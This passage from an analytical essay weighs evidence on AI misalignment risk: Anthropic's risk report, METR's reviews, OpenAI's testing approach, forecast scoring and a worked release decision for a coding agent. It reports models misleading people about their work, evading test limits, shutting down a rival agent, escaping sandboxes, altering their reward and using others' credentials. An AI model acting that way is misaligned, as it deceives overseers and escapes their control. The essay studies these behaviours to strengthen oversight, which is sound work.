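The argument covers first whether a model has a dangerous fault and then whether Anthropic's precautions would contain it. The first part distinguishes context-dependent misalignment from pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's conduct across most situations. It uses four lines of evidence about severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered.

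| Evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training deliberately designed to be adverse | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely that they produced it |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

So the combined conclusion is stronger than any of the four lines of evidence would support alone. This is reasonable if the four lines would miss different bad models. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is bad, and each of four checks misses half of all bad models. Passing all four lowers that chance to 1.5 per cent if the checks miss bad models independently, but only to 11 per cent if they all miss the same ones.

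The two lines of Anthropic's argument probably overlap. Earlier models are reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed their faults, and it looked for those faults with assessments similar to the latest one. A model that recognises tests could therefore weaken both lines. Anthropic acknowledges that this evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also lists three other limitations of its argument, which are that models may be better at acting covertly than it thinks, that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent faults may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A sudden change with scale would particularly undermine the first line, which relies on earlier models.

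Anthropic treats context-dependent misalignment differently, claiming mainly that the expected harm is low and that its precautions would probably contain a catastrophe, not that the fault is very unlikely to exist. This fits the evidence, because a clean record does little to rule out a fault with a rare trigger. The precautions are weaker against a pervasive fault, where Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent catastrophic harm.

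The overall rating of this risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, published between those dates, had already called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reported that the reasons for the increase included Mythos 5's behaviour in tests built to provoke it. It misled people about the quality of its work, tried to get around the limits of test environments and, when it shared a workspace with other agents, shut down a competitor.

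An experiment that Anthropic published two weeks later bears on both lines of evidence about training. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked internal systems and other organisations' infrastructure, and altered its own reward. It had not behaved comparably before this training, and neither had Anthropic's released models.

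This result is partly reassuring, because the harmful conduct was easy to see once it existed and released models showed nothing like it. But Anthropic had also found reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfigurations in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was actually using. Its training had therefore included some of what produced the bad model, though in much smaller amounts. "Somewhat unlikely" seems about as strong a conclusion as the evidence about training can support.

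### Outside reviews

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) sums up the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

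Such a review can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but it can't uncover a transcript that Anthropic left out. The missed fourth intrusion was discovered while Anthropic was preparing raw transcripts for METR, which suggests that asking for the underlying records can be as useful as checking the argument.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much more access, including to a private version of the document and extensive unpublished data. It covered a different section, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research. It also agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers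 spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the related study, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from what they published. Outside reviewers still get access only if a company's policies allow it.

The two reviews cover different risks, so we can't infer that more access would have changed the October verdict. But with any outside assessment, it would be useful for the company to ask whether the reviewers chose what to look at or only read what the maker gave them.

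### OpenAI's three-part approach

OpenAI wrote in *How we measure alignment* that it combines evidence from fixed tests for known failures, observation of models during training and real work, and AI agents that search for new ways to make a model misbehave. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* dates that publication to December 3, 2026.

The fixed tests cover failures such as getting around restrictions, hiding obstacles from users, carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, and taking destructive actions. OpenAI can repeat these tests on each new model, so they are good at catching known problems that return. Observation covers a wider range of tasks and can reveal problems before training ends. OpenAI tracks warning flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The searching agents cover failures that are too rare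 or too serious to wait for, but their results depend on the auditors' methods and resources, as РБК-Україна notes.

Each part can improve the others. When a search finds a failure that the fixed tests missed, OpenAI checks it and adds a new test, which the next model must also pass. Replayed conversations combine features of the first two parts, since every model gets the same real tasks. But when an agent's work is replayed, inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that it is a test, a weakness that ordinary tests share.

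OpenAI puts more emphasis than Anthropic on gathering different kinds of evidence and less on how much each should count. In its post, OpenAI doesn't rate the strength of each part of the evidence or give a rule for what to do when the parts conflict. It does make such decisions in practice, as when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it has begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It wants adversarial searches to become a core source of evidence for these cases. A company that relies on OpenAI's models would learn more from the safety cases than from a list of tests, because OpenAI has to state in each case what would follow if one of the premises were false.

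### Scoring the people who predict

Every method so far ends with a prediction of how a model will behave. In 2024, Alan Chan, a researcher in AI governance, proposed testing those predictions directly, in what he called prediction evaluations. Forecasters predict a model's behaviour in tests they haven't seen, and are then scored against what the model does. The forecaster could be the developer's safety team, an outside organisation or a statistical method.

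This is attractive because a new agent starts with no track record, but the people or methods predicting its behaviour may have one covering its last ten predecessors. OpenAI's blind forecasts for GPT-5.4 were roughly this kind of test, except that real use took the place of an unseen test. Developers also have reason to doubt their own foresight. A post by OpenAI's chief scientist describes the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

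Suppose the company keeps 1,000 staged jobs secret, and the disk is full in 100 of them. The agent makes unauthorised deletions in 20 of the full-disk jobs and in none of the others. One forecaster had given every job a 2 per cent chance of an unauthorised deletion. A second had given the full-disk jobs a 20 per cent chance and the others 0.1 per cent. Both expected about 20 deletions, so comparing overall rates couldn't separate them. A common alternative is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened. A score closer to zero is better, and the first forecaster scores about −98 and the second about −51.

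The second forecaster knew under what conditions the agent would fail, as well as how often. The company needs to know those conditions when its work changes. If full-disk jobs became twice as common, the first forecaster would still expect 20 deletions, while the second would correctly expect about 40.

The tests have to stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train the model to behave predictably only on those tests. They also have to include unfamiliar situations, or a forecaster could do well by assuming that nothing changes.

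A forecaster's upper limits on failure rates must hold 59 times in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they hold at least 95 per cent of the time. If the forecaster sets one limit for each of 20 kinds of failure per model, three releases would supply 60 limits. But a surprise in training could cause a model to exceed many of its limits at once, so three releases might provide little more evidence than three independent trials.

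Forecasting scores also depend mostly on failures common enough to happen during the test. Nobody can build a good record by predicting that a failure will occur in 1 task in 10 million rather than 1 in a million, because it will almost certainly not occur during the test at either rate. A good record is therefore a reason to give more weight to forecasts about familiar failures, but a much weaker reason to trust forecasts about events that have never happened.

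### A decision on the agent's two claims

The company can now decide what to do with a new version of its coding agent. Suppose it has replayed the old version's 1.5 million tasks through the new one and found no unauthorised deletions. After checking the replay, it counts every ten replayed tasks as one real task, so the replay is equivalent to 150,000 real tasks. In staged risky jobs, the new version did no worse than the old one. The company gives the old version's record no weight.

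The company has a nightly check for missing files. To test it, the company planted 50 harmless deletions, and the check and the reviewers together found 45. At 95 per cent confidence, they catch at least 80 per cent of such deletions.

To claim fewer than 1 unauthorised deletion in 100,000 tasks, the company needs 300,000 clean tasks. The replay supplies half, and the other 150,000 must come from real use. Allowing for deletions that go unnoticed raises that second figure to 187,500. On the schedule above, the agent reaches that number during its twelfth day, and the nightly check confirms the result on the thirteenth. The company should start the staged release if it has good backups, and make the claim on day 13 if nothing has gone wrong. It can then rely on the claim for about 62 days.

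Several findings would change this decision:

- One unauthorised deletion would not refute the claim, but it would remove the support for it. The company should stop widening the agent's use, find the cause and restart the count if it changes the agent. Seven in 300,000 tasks would be good evidence that the claim is false.
- If the agent deleted something and covered it up, the company could no longer assume that it catches 80 per cent of deletions. It would have to discard the clean record for that kind of failure until it had a check that the agent couldn't deceive.
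- If a new set of planted deletions showed that the company catches only half, the agent would need 300,000 clean tasks in real use, and the claim would have to wait until about day 19.
- If the replay turned out to understate the old agent's deletions by more than a factor of ten, the company would have to reduce its value or drop it.

Supporting the claim of fewer than 1 in 10 million would take 30 million clean tasks, but the agent will do only about 1.5 million before its maker replaces it. Neither the replay nor a clean audit can provide the missing evidence. The company should therefore not give the agent sole control over irreplaceable data.

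It can still let the agent work near that data if it changes the claim to one about permanent loss, which is its real concern. A permanent loss requires both an unauthorised deletion and a failure to restore the data. If the agent makes such a deletion in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, and restoring fails in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, permanent losses will occur in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks.

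The company can test both parts, but it needs 97.5 per cent confidence in each to have 95 per cent confidence in the combined claim. This raises the 3 in the rule of three to 3.69. The company then has to restore the data after each of 369 staged deletions, which a team could automate and finish in a few days. The agent needs 369,000 clean tasks, of which the replay supplies 150,000. Allowing for missed deletions raises the remaining 219,000 to about 274,000, so the company could make the claim on day 17.

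The multiplication is valid only if restoring works equally well for the deletions that the agent would make. If the agent could reach the backups, the same mistake might destroy both copies, as happened at PocketOS. A deletion might also go unnoticed until the last good backup had expired. So the backups must be on a system for which the agent has no credentials, and must last longer than the longest plausible delay in noticing a loss. OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, so the company should have its auditors try to reach the backups with other people's credentials.

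One failed restoration, or any way for the agent to reach the backups, would reverse the decision to let it work near this data. A pooled record of 30 million clean tasks from a hundred companies running the same version could reverse the refusal to give it sole control, but only if the companies showed that they would have noticed any deletions and had evidence that their tasks were close to independent.

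When the maker releases the next version, the agent's count returns to zero. The 369 restorations remain good evidence as long as the backup system stays the same and the new agent deletes data in similar ways. Testing the backups therefore gives the company more lasting assurance than watching any one version of the agent.
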